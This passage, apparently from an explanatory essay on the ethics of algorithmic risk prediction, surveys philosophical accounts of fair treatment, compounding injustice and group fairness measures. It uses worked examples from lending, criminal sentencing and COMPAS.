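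Munch and Knudsen object that disregarding someone's autonomy is not the same as disregarding her individuality. A person who wrongfully locks a woman up violates her autonomy but may know exactly who she is. They propose that the duty is instead to pay attention to people as agents, which sometimes means recognising that they act together as a group.

### Predictors that people can control

Jorgensen reads the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. Wrongdoing by some people doesn't weaken anyone else's claim against extra costs, even if they belong to the same group. In her view, criminal law may use a factor to predict what someone will do only if it meets at least three conditions:

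- **Control:** people can deliberately change or avoid the factor.
- **Transparency:** the public knows about its use in enough detail to criticise or reform the system.
- **Burdens:** any unavoidable extra burdens are outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear them.

The first condition excludes age, sex and race. It also excludes neighbourhood, income and schooling, because a theoretical chance of escaping a poor area does not satisfy it. Dancy (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that punishment should respond to choices people make when they have the knowledge and resources to choose otherwise. Some risk tools instead rate offenders as higher risk if they have experienced parental neglect or domestic violence.

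The second condition encourages gaming, since people can change a published factor without changing what it was supposed to measure. Jorgensen replies that this isn't always a problem. Students who practise for a law school admissions test also improve the reasoning skills that law schools want. The lender's applicants may become safer borrowers by setting up automatic payments, but only if missed bills themselves cause defaults.

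Machine learning raises a further problem because it can find connections nobody expected. Suppose a model learns a correlation between moving house in winter and reoffending. Everyone who moved in winter then gets a higher risk score for something they had no reason to avoid at the time. Jorgensen compares this to a retroactive law.

She doubts that tools for predicting street crime can meet her conditions, because many of the best predictors measure poverty. She sees more scope for tools that predict white-collar crime, where each offence tends to have more victims. The people under extra scrutiny are also relatively well off, and the scrutiny is little more than a hassle for them.

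In *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), Sabera argues that Jorgensen has reduced a right that protects autonomy to a matter of fair distribution. Sabera combines Eidelson's account with negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve. On this view, a court that adds a year to a sentence because of a high risk score punishes the offender for something he hasn't done, however fair or transparent the score is.

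She also questions whether people control the factors that Jorgensen would allow. For instance, defendants answer a COMPAS question about how often they feel discouraged, and their answer may depend heavily on where they grew up. She thinks the exception for white-collar crime gets the seriousness of offences backwards, because it would allow predictions to increase the penalty for fraud but not for homicide.

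That last objection succeeds against longer sentences, which Jorgensen's exception seems to allow, but is weaker against extra audits, which are not punishments. Sabera's case against using statistical predictions is also weaker for policing than for sentencing. She relies on Eidelson's account, which permits statistical evidence. She would still let governments use algorithms to look for the causes of crime, as long as the resulting policies respected individual rights.

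### Judging a profile by its burdens

Hinsch calls a practice wrongful discrimination if its benefits can't justify the burdens it imposes, when the interests of the people it disadvantages count at least as much as anyone else's. This test doesn't depend on the type of evidence used, so neither profiling nor using a protected attribute is automatically wrong.

The burden depends partly on what other organisations do. A woman whom one employer rejects because of her sex can apply elsewhere, but if most employers do the same, she may not find work. Hinsch says that a lone sexist employer, though morally objectionable, isn't engaged in wrongful discrimination. This is odd, since the law allows a woman to sue a single employer. But cumulative burdens matter for lending. If every lender refuses people with a missed bill, those people lose access to credit, and no single lender's calculation of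 costs and benefits would show it.

Hinsch also sketches an index of how fair a profile is as a procedure. If t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the index is

$$\beta t-f$$

where β is the weight given to catching true cases. Consider the earlier example in which employers pay group B less, so that 60% of B and 20% of A have missed a bill. The lender's rule has a t of 60% and an f of 15.6% in group A, and 90% and 52.5% in group B. With β at 1, the index is 0.44 for A and 0.38 for B. With β at 2, it is 1.04 for A and 1.28 for B, so the rule looks fairer for B, although it refuses more than half of B's reliable borrowers. The index therefore can't replace the question of whether the burdens are reasonable, and Hinsch keeps the two separate.

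Drawing on Aristotle's idea of equity, he adds that decision-makers have a duty not to act on a profile if they know, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about the person being judged.

### When an accurate rule compounds an injustice

Suppose an employer underpays a woman because of her ethnicity. She runs short of money and misses a bill. The lender, which knows nothing about her employer, correctly scores her at 30% and refuses her a car loan. Without a car, she can't take a better job. The employer's injustice has harmed her a second time, even though her records are accurate, which they would not be in a case of label bias.

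The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She argues that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, even if they had no part in it. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so the principle doesn't forbid every such refusal.

Jorgensen argues that in criminal justice it is patently unfair to use signs of disadvantage to justify imposing further burdens on victims of an unjust distribution. Using risk scores only to help people doesn't fully avoid the problem, because if courts shorten sentences for people with low scores, the benefit goes mainly to those who were not disadvantaged to begin with. She suggests that a partial reform could be worse than none, because winning political support for further change is harder once only marginalised people bear the burdens.

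One objection to Hellman's principle is that it covers too much. A hospital that hires only qualified surgeons turns away people whom bad schools kept out of medicine. Hellman can reply that patients' safety outweighs the reason against turning them away. But then the principle settles few cases until someone says how strong that reason is.

It is also unclear why a lender should lose money because an employer underpaid someone. Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), draws a comparison with a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Likewise, a government could enforce equal pay, which would help underpaid workers more than loss-making loans would. This is a good argument for enforcing equal pay, but it doesn't help the woman who needs a car if the government fails to act.

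The lender may not know where an injustice has occurred, either. Its records show a missed bill but not its cause, so it would have to ask applicants about their private lives to find out who had been underpaid. A loan can also compound an injustice if it leaves an underpaid borrower with a debt she can't pay.

### Coins, rooms and people

Hedden argues that most group fairness measures can't show that a learned pattern is unfair, because a perfectly fair rule can fail them. In his example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The rule uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. In the table, the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

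| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The rule fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. But it doesn't treat anyone worse because of their room. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%. Hedden concludes that none of these three criteria is necessary for fairness. Of the 11 criteria he considers, he rules out all except calibration within groups.

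He accepts that room membership, unlike race, has no history of oppression behind it and does not influence which coin a person gets. He also accepts that failing one of the measures can be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. Someone can toss one coin a thousand times and learn its chance of heads without looking at any other coin. But a lender can't lend to one applicant a thousand times, so it has to use data about other people. Hertweck and her colleagues accept that Hedden's example is valid, but deny that it shows the measures are unnecessary for predictions that rely on such data.

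Hedden's paper includes a version with people instead of coins, which meets part of this objection. The people can have any features and behave in any way, their scores match their true probabilities, and he again assigns them to rooms at random. But this version assumes that each person has a true probability for the score to match. The applicant's score was 30%, 10% or 50% depending on which facts the lender recorded, and she has no label to show which was right.

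Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If what justifies refusing a loan is that the person would default, then everyone who would repay should have the same chance of getting one. The lender's rule violates this principle in the unequal pay example, because it refuses 15.6% of A's reliable borrowers and 52.5% of B's. If the justification is instead a person's risk when she applies, the rule satisfies the principle, since everyone with a missed bill has the same 30% risk and gets the same answer. The dispute over fairness measures therefore depends on whether an applicant's risk is a good enough reason to refuse her, which is what the applicant disputes in her complaint.

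### An applicant who would have repaid

None of these accounts implies that refusing the applicant is unfair merely because the applicant would have repaid. Hinsch comes closest, because he counts a false positive as an injustice to the individual. But he also thinks that acting on a sound profile can be fair when nothing more is known about the person. The accounts differ on which further facts would make the refusal unfair.

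If the lender could easily have learned that she had kept her job, both Lippert-Rasmussen and Hinsch would say it should have asked. Eidelson's answer depends on whether keeping the job reflects her own choices. If she missed the bill because she was in hospital and the lender had no reasonable way of knowing, the lender meets Lippert-Rasmussen's test but not Jorgensen's control condition, because no choice open to her would have prevented the missed bill. If the cause was an unjustly low wage, Hellman's principle also counts against refusing her. If every other lender would refuse her too, Hinsch's objection is stronger, but she has no further complaint under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition.

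Jorgensen wrote her conditions for the state's use of force, and a private lender may not owe applicants as much. If the conditions did apply, the burdens condition would be hard to meet, because the lender's profits don't benefit the people it refuses. On the figures that Liu and colleagues assumed, those people lose as a group by being refused, since a loan raises the average credit score of people with a 70% chance of repaying. That weakens a defense the lender might give, that refusal protects them from debt because 30% of them would default.

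Sabera's argument doesn't apply here, because refusing a loan is not a punishment. It would apply if a court used the same 30% figure to lengthen a sentence.

### Whether a human judge would do better

A loan officer can ask an applicant why she missed a bill, which a fixed rule can't do. This is the main advantage of human judgment under Eidelson's account and Hinsch's duty of equity. But it helps only if the officer asks and can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

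Human judges can rely on the same kind of inference as a risk tool. Chiao compares a judge who defers to a risk tool with one who considers a defendant's age, sex, demeanour, criminal record, employment and drug use. The second judge also relies on generalisations about other people. The tool's generalisations have been tested against data, whereas the judge's come from personal experience. Age and sex fail Jorgensen's control condition whichever judge uses them.

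Human judges are also less transparent than they may seem. A judge can give reasons, but they may not be the ones that drove the decision. Hinsch points out that computer profiles are, at least in principle, easier to monitor than intuition because people have to program them explicitly. An auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, as in the paired tests, but can't do that with a judge who remembers the case.

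Evidence on accuracy doesn't clearly favour either side. Jorgensen cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted reoffending from seven facts about each defendant. They were right about roughly 68% of both Black and white defendants, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants was 10 percentage points for the human predictions and 15 for COMPAS. The participants were not judges and held no hearings, so the study can't show how well judges would do. It does show that COMPAS set a low standard, and that a simple rule using only age and previous convictions did at least as well.

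Combining a person with a tool can also make things worse. Jorgensen warns against letting a high score be sufficient for an unfavourable decision but not necessary. Suppose a judge would wrongly detain 20% of harmless defendants and the tool would wrongly flag 30%, and their mistakes are independent. If either is enough to detain someone, the share of harmless defendants detained is

$$1-0.8\times0.7=44\%$$

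If detention requires both, the share falls to 6%, although the court will also release more people who go on to offend.

The lender could similarly let its staff overturn refusals but not approvals. Suppose they overturn half of the 1,400 wrong refusals and a fifth of the 600 right ones. The lender then makes 700 loans that are repaid and 120 that default. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, it gains 220. If the staff can't tell which refusals are wrong and overturn half of each kind, the lender loses 500. Exceptions can also favour people who know how to ask for them, so the lender would need to record who gets one as well as whether they repay.
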